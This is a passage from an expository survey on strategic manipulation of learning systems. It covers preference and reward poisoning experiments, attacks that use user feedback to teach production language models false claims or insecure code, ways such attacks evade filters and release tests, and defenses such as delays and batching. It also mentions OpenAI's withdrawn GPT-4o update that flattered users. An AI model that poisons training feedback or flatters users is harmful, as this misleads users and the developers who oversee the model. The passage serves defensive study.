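If recruits make fewer than a quarter of the choices, they delay the move toward cats but can't stop it. Recruits who always chose dogs would have more influence, and with 10% of the choices they could keep dogs at 15% of the pictures indefinitely.

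Real photos limit the damage from a large attack, but they also keep the model from giving honest users what they want. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, adding real images likewise pulled the model toward the mix in the real data without restoring the mix that users preferred.

They prove that honest users' average satisfaction keeps rising if the recruits' preferences are positively correlated with those of honest users. If the correlation is negative, satisfaction may fall, though it doesn't in the cat example.

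The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Simulated users scored the categories from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on a selected 25,000 of them. Without an attack, it made more and more airplanes. When the competitor reversed the 20% of preference comparisons that would do the most damage, the generator moved toward the least popular categories and the average score fell steadily. Reversing a random 20% did less damage, and the results varied widely between runs.

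After only one round, the average score was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with the planned attacks. A generator that made every category equally often would score 5.5, so the attacks canceled most or all of the benefit of learning from users.

The competitor in these experiments has considerable advantages. It can see the rival's pictures, its own customers share the tastes of the rival's, and it knows what proportion of its false choices will reach the training data. But it has to recalculate the attack as the rival's model changes, and controlling 20% of the comparisons would be expensive on a popular service. Wei and Zhang note that a competitor may not know how many of its false choices get through, and that their theory assumes each retraining finds the best possible fit to the data.

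An attack on one company may also affect others. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on each other's outputs. In this setting, human choices that would improve a model on its own can have less effect or even make it worse in the long run, because the changes pass through the other models and return to it.

### When reward poisoning can't succeed cheaply

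*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who can change a learner's rewards still cannot achieve some goals on a limited budget, even when the learner has no special defenses.

The attacker sees each action the learner takes and can alter the reward it receives. An attack succeeds if the share of episodes in which the learner departs from the attacker's chosen policy shrinks toward zero, and so does the total size of the alterations, averaged over episodes. The attacker has to leave the rewards for the chosen actions unchanged and make all other actions look worse. Once the learner has settled on the chosen policy, the attacker rarely has to intervene.

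Many learners generalize from one action to another. Suppose a video service recommends clips of two, four or six minutes, and its learner models reward as a linear function of clip length. The true rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the learner should recommend the six-minute clip.

| Length of clip | True reward | Altered reward to promote the two-minute clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
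| 4 minutes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 minutes | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An attacker can get the service to recommend two-minute clips with little tampering, because the altered rewards also form a straight line and the reward for the two-minute clip doesn't change. But on any straight line, the four-minute clip's reward is the average of the other two, so it can't be the best of the three. To promote it, an attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as the learner keeps learning.

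Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this to *linear Markov decision processes*, tasks with many steps in which rewards and the chances of moving between situations are linear functions of a set of features. Their test looks for altered rewards that satisfy three conditions:

- In every situation that the attacker's policy reaches, the chosen action leads to a total future reward at least ε higher than any other action.
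- The rewards for the chosen actions stay the same.
- The coefficients of the altered rewards stay within a fixed limit.

The attack is possible on a small budget if and only if some set of altered rewards makes ε greater than zero. Finding the largest possible ε means solving a convex quadratic program, which standard software can do efficiently.

If the learner kept a separate estimate for each clip, the attacker could simply lower the rewards for the two-minute and six-minute clips. Generalizing therefore protects the learner here, whereas it made the learner vulnerable in the cheap talk experiments in the previous section.

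An attacker who doesn't know how the task works has to estimate it during the attack. With the paper's two-stage method, the total amount of manipulation and the number of episodes in which the learner deviates both grow roughly as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the learner would deviate in 10% of episodes over a run of 10,000 and in 1% over a run of 100 million. A different attack may still work if this method fails.

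The researchers tested the predictions on three simulated control tasks, including one in which the attacker tried to make a running robot go backward. They had a program learn an approximately linear description of each task, then applied the test to that description. The table shows how often the attack succeeded or failed as predicted, judged by the learner's final behavior.

| Task | Attack succeeded when predicted to | Attack failed when predicted to |
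|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car climbing a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The same task could be vulnerable under one learned description and resistant under another, so a developer could in principle choose a description that blocks the most harmful goals. But the guarantee applies to the linear description and might not hold for the original task. It also covers only one policy at a time, so a learner that resists one goal may be easy to steer toward another that is almost as useful to the attacker.

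The attacker in this model is much more powerful than someone voting on a chatbot's answers, because it can change every reward. Where even this attacker can't succeed with small changes to the rewards, a voter who controls a small part of the feedback can't succeed either. But large language models are far from linear, so the result doesn't show which false claims voters could teach them.

### How real pipelines differ from the experiments

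The attackers in the experiments described above supplied between 9% and 40% of the feedback. An ordinary user of a large product supplies far less. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, so 1,000 false reactions in two hours would be 0.003% of requests.

Whether that makes an attack harmless depends partly on how the developer trains the model. In 2025 experiments, Hilel and colleagues updated the model after every 33 examples. Adding ordinary votes produced more updates, but the attacker's votes still strongly influenced the updates that included them. This may be why 10,000 ordinary votes helped so little. Composer's training uses large batches because the rewards are noisy. If a program averages millions of reactions into one update, a few hundred false ones have little influence, except on subjects that few other users ask about.

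Some types of feedback are also harder to fake than others. Anyone can click a thumbs-up button, but part of Composer's reward depends on what people do with its code, so an attacker would have to act like a programmer who wanted the bad code. But this kind of feedback may not reveal a hidden flaw. Code that skips a security check usually runs normally, so an honest programmer may well keep it and reward the model for writing it.

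Release tests could also miss a false claim or an insecure habit that a new version had learned, because the attacks by Hilel and colleagues left general ability almost unchanged. To catch it, a developer would need to test for that particular claim or habit. Tests can miss even a flaw that affects most conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and blamed the problem partly on new training signals from user feedback. The company later wrote that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and A/B tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

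Developers may also filter out suspicious feedback before training. Hilel and colleagues point out that commercial providers don't disclose enough about their filters for outsiders to know whether the attack would work on them. Wei and Zhang note that filters that remove unusual votes can also remove the real preferences of minority groups. An attacker can avoid some filters by staying close to normal behavior, and Wei and Zhang's planned attack includes a penalty for departing too far from it. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception* suggests letting outside annotators veto users' feedback, which would require someone to check the answers and not just the voting patterns.

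Other companies are building similar loops. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, uses feedback from real users to guide its training runs. Cursor's engineers were considering versions of Composer for individual organizations or types of work. Strangers would have less influence on a model trained only on one company's feedback, but a dishonest employee would supply a much larger share of the data, with fewer honest users to offset their feedback.

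## How the speed of retraining shifts the advantage

Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours, while its users might take weeks to change how they work with it. In many repeated games, the slower side has the advantage of leading, because the faster side finishes adjusting before the slower side moves again.

### Why the slower side leads

In the game from the first section, the row player earns 1 per round from U and 2 from D once the column player has adjusted.

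Suppose the two players play once a day. The row player can change its action only once a week, while the column player always plays the best response to the row player's previous action. If the row player switches from U to D, it earns nothing on the first day and 2 on each of the other six, for a weekly total of 12. If it later switches back to U, it earns 3 on the first day and 1 on each of the others, for a total of 9. The row player can discover that D is better by comparing weekly totals, without knowing the column player's payoffs or learning rule.

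If the column player is slower, the row player plays U whether the column player chooses L or R. The column player earns 1 from L and 0 from R, so it chooses L, and the row player gets 1 a day instead of 2.

The gap in speed has to be large enough for D to look better than U. If the row player switched every two days, it would earn a total of 2 after switching to D and 4 after switching to U, so U would look better. In this example, the row player earns more after switching to D only if it waits more than four days between switches.

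Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a developer whose model makes decisions about people. Play approaches the outcome in which the developer leads if the developer updates much more slowly than people adapt, and the outcome in which the people lead if the developer updates much faster. The proofs assume that each side learns competently and that the losses are well behaved.

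A developer that retrains quickly only has to use the latest data, but a slow one must learn how people would respond to models it hasn't released. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyze, the developer releases a slightly altered model, waits for people to adapt, measures the loss, and uses the result to choose the next model. Halving the guaranteed bound on the average excess loss takes 16 times as many releases.

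*Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes a similar method, in which the leader holds each strategy fixed until the follower has nearly settled. If the leader doesn't know how fast the follower learns, it can plan for the slowest plausible follower.

Developers of recommender systems probably adapt faster than their users. *Stay or Stray* (2026) assumes that these systems update their parameters much more often than users as a group change their behavior. Users can therefore lead, as the ride-hailing drivers did, but they have to notice how the system responds and plan around it.

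### A model that does better by following

Zrnic and colleagues use linear regression to show that a learner can benefit from being led. The example is easiest to follow with a single feature.

Suppose a model predicts people's outcomes from a measured feature *x*, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The true outcome equals *x* exactly. The model predicts θ*x*, and its loss is half the average squared error. Everyone wants a higher prediction and can exaggerate the feature by up to 2, which doesn't change the true outcome. If everyone exaggerates by μ, the losses are

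model: ½[(1 − θ)² + (μθ)²]

people: −μθ.

The first term in the model's loss is the error from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the error from relying on exaggerated values. A negative loss for the people means that they gain.

If the developer leads, people exaggerate by the full 2 whenever θ is positive. The developer's best choice is then θ = 0.2, which gives the model a loss of 0.4 and the people a loss of −0.4.

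If the people lead, the developer responds to their exaggeration with θ = 1/(1 + μ²). The people's gain is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1. At that point, the developer sets θ to 0.5, the model's loss falls to 0.25, and the people's loss falls to −0.5. Both sides benefit because people exaggerate less and the model can rely more on the feature.

| Most that people can exaggerate | Model's loss if developer leads | Model's loss if people lead | People's loss if developer leads | People's loss if people lead |
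|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

The order makes no difference when the limit is 1 or less, because people then exaggerate as much as they can in either case.

Fast retraining produces this benefit only if people realize that exaggerating less will make the next model rely more on what they report. If they treat the current model as fixed, they exaggerate by 2, the developer retrains to θ = 0.2, and the losses are 0.4 and −0.4 again.

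They also have to act together. In a large population, when θ is 0.5, one person who exaggerates by 2 instead of 1 gets a prediction that is 0.5 higher and has almost no effect on the next model, so everyone is tempted to exaggerate more. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the population as a single player.

The example also leaves out the constant term that most regressions include. Since everyone exaggerates by the same amount, a constant could subtract the exaggeration and reduce the model's loss to zero.

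Zrnic and colleagues' second example is a logistic regression that sorts people into a positive and a negative class. Only people who belong in the negative class alter their features, and a constant can't undo this manipulation. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the people lead, and they ran simulations to see when both do better. In each simulation, the slower side updated 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 100 or 200 times between consecutive slow updates.

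| Limit on manipulation | Share in the positive class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of at most 2 | 10% or 50% | Both sides do better when people lead |
| Shift of at most 2 | 90% | No difference in the long run |
| Shift of at most 1 | 10%, 50% or 90% | No difference in the long run |
| Low cost of shifting | All shares tested | Both sides do better when people lead |
| Cost 20 times as high | 90% | No difference in the long run |

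The order of play therefore matters most when many people have a reason to manipulate the model and can do so cheaply.

### When following is costly

A seller that learns its prices can lose almost all its revenue by following the buyer, like the earlier seller whose buyer refused to pay more than 0.01. If that seller rarely changed its price and the buyer adapted quickly, the seller could charge almost the full 0.8 that the item was worth to the buyer. A buyer who leads does best by refusing more often, which reduces the seller's revenue, whereas the people in the regression did best as leaders by manipulating less.

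Fast retraining can also hurt a learner when nobody plans ahead. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and loan applicants who gradually adopt whichever strategies have been earning more. Moderate lenders accept applicants who fake their records. Strict lenders catch fakers but also reject creditworthy applicants who haven't made an extra effort to improve their applications. In one version of the model, strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify.

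In the paper's examples, a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, improving costs 5, and faking a record costs 1. A lender earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 50 if not. Suppose 85% of applicants are creditworthy. At the start, half the lenders are strict, half the creditworthy applicants improve, and half the others fake their records.

Improving is worthwhile for applicants at first, because half of the lenders require it. But moderate lenders earn slightly more than strict ones, so lenders begin to relax their standards. If lenders adapt ten times as fast as applicants, every applicant in the model ends up improving, and lenders earn 10 per applicant. If lenders adapt 100 times as fast, almost all of them become moderate before applicants have time to improve. Applicants then stop improving, and those who aren't creditworthy fake their records. Lenders earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1 per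 applicant.

Slow lenders do better here because they stay strict long enough to change what applicants do. Applicants are better off with fast lenders, by 5 each if they are creditworthy and 4 if they aren't.

### Learning rates in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading. In matching pennies, for example, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can always win. But a no-regret learner moves toward its best response gradually, at a speed that depends on its learning rate.

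*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calculates how much an optimizer that knows the learner's rule can win above the value of the game. The results cover *follow-the-regularized-leader*, a family of no-regret algorithms that includes exponential weights. These algorithms favor actions with high total payoffs but penalize putting too much weight on a few of them. The learning rate η stays constant, and the learner can lose in two ways.

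A slow learner loses points while it works out which actions are bad. Suppose it chooses between two doors each round, and one always takes away a point. With exponential weights and learning rate η, the chance that it picks the bad door after *t* rounds is 1/(1 + *e*^(η*t*)), so its total loss over a long game is about 0.69/η. If the bad door takes away only a tenth of a point, the learner takes ten times as long to rule it out and loses about the same total.

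A fast learner loses because the optimizer can lead it back and forth. In matching pennies, suppose the optimizer alternates heads and tails. The learner starts out equally likely to play either side, leans toward heads after seeing heads, and still favors heads when the optimizer shows tails. The optimizer wins about η points every two rounds.

The table shows both kinds of loss over 10,000 rounds. The second and third columns omit constants, and the last two give the losses in these examples.

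| Learning rate | 1/rate | Rate × rounds | Loss from the bad door | Loss in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 693 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 7 | 498 |

The two terms balance when the rate is 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Each is then about √*T*, so the loss per round still shrinks toward zero as *T* grows.

The first kind of loss grows with the number of inferior actions and disappears if there are none, as in matching pennies. The second requires at least two equally good actions that the optimizer can make the learner switch between. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that large random games almost always have such a pair. The minimum gain they guarantee the optimizer is negligible when each side has 30 actions, but in a simulation of such a game the optimizer clearly earned more by alternating than by repeating its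 best fixed strategy.

The penalty also affects how much a learner loses. A learner with a Euclidean penalty can reduce the probability of a bad action to zero, while exponential weights always leaves it some probability. In the experiments, the Euclidean learner lost less than the exponential-weights learner to a fixed strategy but more to an alternating one.

All of these learners could see what every action would have earned, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also tested learners that saw only the payoff from the action they took. These learners still lost points to a fixed strategy when they had inferior actions, but alternating had no clear effect. In rock-paper-scissors, the median gain from alternating was close to zero, and results varied widely across 500 runs. The researchers think it somewhat more likely that random variation hid the gain than that the gain disappeared.

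### Small steps, taken often

Retraining frequency affects this kind of game differently from the learning rate. Suppose the learner in matching pennies keeps the same running totals but deploys a new policy only every ten rounds. The optimizer can show heads for ten rounds, so that the new policy favors heads, and then show tails for the next ten. The table shows the optimizer's winnings with this plan over 10,000 rounds.

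| Learner deploys a new policy | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 5 | 50 | 498 |
| Every 10 rounds | 50 | 498 | 3,808 |
| Every 100 rounds | 498 | 3,808 | 5,000 |

Waiting ten times as long between deployments hurts the learner as much as raising its learning rate tenfold. Each new policy reflects ten times as much one-sided evidence, and the optimizer has ten times as long to exploit that policy.

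The learner could compensate with a lower learning rate, but it would then take longer to rule out bad actions. If it deployed every 100 rounds, it would need a learning rate of 0.0001 to hold its loss in matching pennies to 50 points. At that rate, it would lose about 3,800 points to the bad door, compared with 70 when it deploys every round with a learning rate of 0.01.

Frequent small updates are therefore the safest choice in these examples. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also show that if updates were continuous, the optimizer's payoff would depend only on its average play, so it would gain nothing by alternating. They conjecture that learners that can move only a limited distance each round lose less to alternating play but take longer to abandon bad actions.

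### Noise and falling learning rates

Real learners often have imperfect records. A goalkeeper preparing for a penalty kick may rely on video and on mistaken reports about the kicker. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask whether such errors protect a learner in a zero-sum game by making it harder to predict. The optimizer in their model knows the learning rule but never sees the errors. The learning rate falls over time, as in many practical algorithms.

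A learner whose rate falls over time loses far less while finding the right action. If the rate in the two-door example is 1/√*t*, the learner takes large steps early and loses only about 2 points, however long the game lasts. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, under certain conditions on the noise and the learning rule, an optimizer that repeats one fixed strategy can win at most a constant amount above the game's value.

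An optimizer can do better by varying its play. If it alternates, it still earns an amount proportional to the sum of the learning rates, as long as the learner keeps responding. In matching pennies without noise, the optimizer earns about 100 points over 10,000 rounds when the learning rate is 1/√*t*.

The other new method exploits how a learner chooses between actions that look equally good. Suppose the optimizer hides in one of two places and the learner searches one of them. If the learner searches the wrong place, the optimizer wins 2 points for hiding in the first place or 1 point for hiding in the second. The learner should search the first place two-thirds of the time. But if the optimizer hides there one-third of the time, both searches do equally well on average, so a learner using exponential weights will search each place half the time.

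The optimizer can profit by choosing the first hiding place slightly more often, but it has to make this change gradually because the learner will notice. As the learning rate falls, the learner responds less to the same evidence, so the optimizer can keep choosing that place more often without changing the learner's behavior much. The optimizer's total gain grows in proportion to 1 divided by the final learning rate. In this example the gain is small, about 3 points over 10,000 rounds at a rate of 1/√*t*.

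Whether noise interferes with these methods depends on whether the errors accumulate. If each round's error replaces the last one, the falling learning rate shrinks its influence, and the learner eventually behaves as it would without noise. If the errors add up in the learner's running totals, they typically grow in proportion to √*t*. When the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√*t*, the accumulated errors eventually overwhelm the learner's penalty for lopsided choices. The learner then plays one action almost all the time and barely reacts when the optimizer alternates.

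Accumulating noise can protect the learner in matching pennies. Without noise, an optimizer that alternates against a learning rate of *t*^(−1/4) would earn on the order of 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds. With accumulating noise, any plan the optimizer fixes in advance can earn at most on the order of √*T*, or 100 points. But a learning rate of 1/√*t* would give a limit of the same order without any noise, so adding noise is no substitute for choosing a good learning rate.

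### Companies that choose their own learning rates

Sometimes both sides use simple learning programs, and the only strategic decision is how fast the programs should learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose programs choose between a high and a low price. Both programs are naive learners that follow the gradient of their own profit, and the firms choose the learning rates at the start.

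In one example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3. The low price is more profitable whatever the rival charges, so both programs end up charging it. The firms' profits depend on how long that takes.

A firm may not want its program to reach the low price as quickly as possible, because cutting sooner gives its rival's program a stronger incentive to cut too. Cutting the price gains a firm 1 when its rival's price is high and 2 when its rival's price is low. The rival's program therefore moves toward the low price nearly twice as fast against a program that always charges the low price as against one that charges the high price 90% of the time.

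Askenazi-Golan and colleagues calculate the first firm's best learning rate when the second firm's rate is 1, both programs start with a 90% chance of choosing the high price, and the firms discount later profits. The best rate is about 0.91, slightly slower than the rival's. For some payoffs of this kind, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose moderate rates. Slower learning then keeps prices high for longer, at the customers' expense.

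The result reverses if undercutting is at least as profitable against a high price as against a low one. Each firm then always gains by learning faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something limits the learning rate.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that faster learning is also always an advantage in zero-sum games. This result is consistent with the losses from high learning rates in matching pennies, because the settings differ. Their programs update continuously and face a rival program that doesn't plan ahead, so neither program alternates moves to exploit a learner that overreacts.

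They also cite a study in which firms choose how often to change their prices, and in which slower pricing technology can be profitable.

### Which assumptions account for the differences

The effect of faster retraining depends on how much the interests of the adversary and the agent conflict, who plans ahead, and whether "faster" means more frequent updates or larger ones.

| Setting | Conflict of interest | Who plans ahead | What gets faster | Effect on the learner |
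|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Partial | People, acting together | Retraining | Helps if people can exaggerate a lot |
| Posted prices | Strong, though both gain from trade | Buyer | Retraining | Hurts |
| Lending | Partial | Nobody | Adaptation by lenders | Can hurt |
| Matching pennies | Complete | Optimizer | Retraining | Helps |
| Matching pennies | Complete | Optimizer | Learning rate | Hurts |
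| Competing firms | Partial | Firms, when they choose their rates | Learning rate | Depends on the gain from undercutting |

Frequent retraining has opposite effects in matching pennies and posted prices because commitment has a different value in each. A seller gains by committing to a high price, and frequent retraining undermines that commitment. In matching pennies, the most a player can guarantee itself is to break even, so it gains nothing by committing and can stay flexible without loss.

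These comparisons mostly treat the other side's speed as fixed. Zrnic and colleagues point out that people may also be able to choose how quickly they adapt. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to adapt more slowly than the other, and in the extreme case they might never interact.

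## Defenses that slow or limit what a learner takes from each interaction

A developer can retrain a model every day but exclude the last month's data, so that a manipulator has to wait a month for any result. The developer can also limit how much any one party contributes to an update. Both measures restrict the data that reaches the learner. No-swap-regret algorithms change the learning rule instead. So do the bidding algorithms in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), which keep an auctioneer from profiting by changing the auction format over time.

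### How a delay reduces the gain from lying

Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that stands between the learner and the optimizer and holds back news of each action for *D* rounds. Whatever the optimizer does now, the learner behaves the same way until *D* rounds have passed, so a misleading action can pay off only after that. If each round is worth at most 1 to the optimizer, and γ is its discount factor, all the later rounds together are worth at most

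γ^*D* + γ^(*D* + 1) + … = γ^*D*/(1 − γ).

An optimizer that maximizes its discounted payoff will never give up more than this amount in the current round. To hold the amount to 0.01 when γ is 0.9, the learner needs 0.9^*D* to be at most 0.001, so *D* must be at least 66 rounds. When γ is 0.99, *D* must be at least 917 rounds.

| Discount factor | Delay for a limit of 0.1 | Delay for a limit of 0.01 | Delay for a limit of 0.001 |
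|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 11,508 | 13,809 |

A stricter limit is cheap, since each tenfold reduction adds only 22 rounds when γ is 0.9. Patience is what makes the delay long.

### Learning from answers that are slightly wrong

Even with the delay, the optimizer may lie when it would lose less than the limit by doing so. In pricing, these lies do little harm. A buyer who values an item at 0.8 might refuse a price of 0.795, which shifts the seller's estimate by less than 0.01.

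In other games, an adversary can do serious damage with a lie that barely reduces its own payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues' main example is a *security game*, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker then chooses one. When two targets are almost equally attractive, the attacker loses almost nothing by switching between them, but the switch may matter a great deal to the defender.

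A simplified version of their algorithm, Clinch, shows how the defender can learn from attacks. Suppose there are two targets, A and B. An attack on an unprotected target earns the attacker 1 at A and 0.5 at B. Each payoff falls in proportion to the target's coverage, the share of the defender's protection that it receives. The defender doesn't know these payoffs.

| Test | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's payoff from A and B | Target attacked | What the defender concludes |
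|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.50, 0.25 | A | A needs at least 50% |
| 2 | 75%, 25% | 0.25, 0.38 | B | B needs at least 25% |
| 3 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.38, 0.31 | A | A needs at least 62.5% |
| 4 | 68.8%, 31.2% | 0.31, 0.34 | B | B needs at least 31.2% |

After each test, the defender gives each target its known minimum and splits the rest equally. Coverage approaches two-thirds for A and one-third for B, and at those levels the attacker earns one-third from either target.

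In the first test, the attacker could hit B to make the defender protect B too heavily. The attacker would lose 0.25 by doing so, far more than the 0.01 it could gain after a suitable delay. By the fourth test, it would lose only 0.03 from the same kind of lie, and even less in later tests. The full algorithm therefore subtracts a small margin from each tested coverage before treating it as a minimum. At the end, the defender also takes a little protection away from the target it would rather see attacked, so that the attacker clearly prefers that target.

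The number of tests Clinch needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, *n*, whereas the best earlier method needed a number proportional to *n*³.

### One test per batch

The simplest way to add a delay of 66 rounds is to run 66 independent copies of the learning algorithm in rotation. Each copy receives the result of its last action before its next turn but has to learn everything from scratch, so the total loss can be 66 times as large.

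Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this loss by working in batches. The learner tries something new in one round, then plays the best option it already knows until it can use the result.

In pricing, this gives a cautious form of binary search. If the buyer accepts the opening price of 0.5, the seller concludes only that the item is worth at least 0.25 to the buyer, to allow for small lies. Each test therefore removes a quarter of the remaining range instead of half. Between tests, the seller posts a price it is confident the buyer will accept. For a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, this price is zero for about the first 77 rounds, then 0.25, then 0.44, and keeps rising toward 0.8.

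Over 10,000 rounds, this seller loses at most about 245 of a possible 8,000. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's rule, which repeats each refused price, limits the loss to about 340 against the same buyer. If the discount factor is 0.99, the maximum loss under batching rises to about 3,100, because the seller must wait about ten times as long between tests.

The table compares the guarantees with those for a myopic opponent, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. *H* is 1/(1 − γ), which is the buyer's horizon in a long game.

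| Problem | Loss to a myopic opponent | Loss to a forward-looking opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Security game with *n* targets | *n* log *T* | *n*(log *T* + *H*) |
| Pricing for a buyer with a fixed value | log *T* | log *T* + *H* log *H* |
| Pricing for a buyer whose value varies randomly | √*T* | √*T* + *H* |

In each case, batching makes the opponent's patience add to the learner's loss instead of multiplying it. The lower bound for patient buyers shows that the seller can't avoid a loss proportional to *H*.

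### When the learner doesn't know the discount factor

A seller that expects a discount factor of 0.9 and waits 66 rounds has little protection against a buyer with a factor of 0.99. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore run several copies of the algorithm with different delays. The first copy uses rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, the second uses rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the third uses rounds 4, 12, 20 and so on. Each copy waits twice as long between turns as the one before it, so 14 copies are enough for 10,000 rounds.

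A patient opponent can mislead the fast copies but not the slow ones. Each copy keeps a range of answers that fit its data. The algorithm starts with the slowest copy's range and narrows it with each faster copy in turn, stopping when a copy's range doesn't overlap with what remains. For example, if the slow copies place a buyer's value between 0.7 and 0.9 and a fast copy places it below 0.3, the algorithm ignores the fast copy.

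The slow copies take much longer to finish learning, so for pricing with a fixed value, the loss is now roughly proportional to log *T* × (*H* + log *T*). Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid multiplying *H* by log *T*.

### Separate rounds for exploring and exploiting

An early version of this idea is the *Phased* algorithm of Amin and colleagues, for buyers whose values vary from round to round. The seller chooses from a fixed list of prices and works in phases, each twice as long as the last. A phase has two parts:

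1. In the *explore* rounds, the seller offers every price on the list the same number of times, in a fixed order.
2. In the *exploit* rounds, the seller offers only the price that earned the most in the explore rounds of that phase.

The buyer has no reason to lie in the exploit rounds, because the seller never uses those answers. It may lie in the explore rounds to get a lower price for the rest of the phase.

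Suppose the seller tests each of four prices about √T times in a phase of T rounds. Each price then gets 32 tests in a phase of 1,024 rounds and 256 in a phase of 65,536. To make a good price look bad, the buyer has to lie in a substantial share of the tests, so longer exploration requires more lies. It also puts more time between the earliest lies and the reward, and an impatient buyer weighs an early loss much more heavily than a late gain.

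The table shows the combined cost of these lies to a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9. Each lie costs 0.05 when the buyer tells it, and the buyer tells all of them just before the exploit rounds, when they are cheapest. The costs are measured in payoffs at the start of the exploit rounds. On the same scale, the buyer's later payoffs total at most 10.

| Number of lies | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|
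| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 96.5 |

Telling more than 28 such lies can't be profitable. If each price is tested 32 times, 28 lies could ruin the results for one price, but with 256 tests of each price, they would affect at most 11% of that price's results.

Exploration also costs the seller money, because it has to keep offering prices it has good reason to think are bad. If the seller offers each price about *L*^α times in a phase of length *L*, where α is between 0 and 1, its total loss grows roughly as *T*^α + *H*^(1/α). Raising α protects better against patient buyers but requires more exploration. With a million rounds and *H* = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is about 5,800 at the best α, compared with about 1,100 for Haghtalab and colleagues' method.

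The guarantee for Phased holds only if a small change in price never greatly changes the chance of a sale. Otherwise, two nearby prices could earn the seller very different amounts, and the buyer could get the seller to pick the worse one at almost no cost to itself.

Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, extended this approach to auctions with several bidders, whose values depend on features of each advertising space. In their design, the seller updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, and each episode is twice as long as the last. The seller also learns only from who won and ignores the size of the bids. A bidder who bids below its true value can therefore lower later reserve prices only by losing auctions it would rather have won.

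When the seller knows how values vary at random, its loss from strategic bidding grows with the square of log *T* and roughly with the square of the bidders' horizon. If this randomness changes over time, the seller must explore more, and its total loss grows roughly as *T*^(2/3).

### Pricing from other buyers' data

A seller can remove buyers' usual reason for lying by never using a buyer's answers to set that buyer's own prices. This condition holds automatically when every buyer is new.

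Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, applied this idea to returning buyers by setting each bidder's reserve price from the other bidders' bids. According to Golrezaei and colleagues, the method can earn any chosen share of the best possible revenue below 100%, even if buyers value later rounds as much as the current one. No delay could achieve this with such patient buyers.

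The method assumes that the items are alike and that all buyers draw their values from the same distribution. If one advertiser values a space at 0.8 and the others value it at 0.3, a reserve based on the others' bids would be about 0.3 for everyone. Without competition from a similar bidder, the seller gives up 0.5 on each sale to the first advertiser. Golrezaei and colleagues cite evidence that buyers in real markets differ.

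*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, considers a seller that doesn't know whether its items are of a high-value or a low-value type. Bids can affect the shared reserve price only by triggering a single permanent increase, which happens as soon as anyone bids above a threshold. With enough competition and a large enough difference between the two types, bidders can gain very little by bidding dishonestly. In the paper's numerical examples, this rule raised revenue by up to 23% compared with a constant reserve. But if all the bidders agreed to stay below the threshold, the reserve would never rise.

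### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm does. Take any two datasets, *X* and *X*′, that differ in a single entry. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[output in *S*, given *X*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[output in *S*, given *X*′] + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, changing one record can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most about 11%. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people's data, but it also limits how much one false bid can change later prices.

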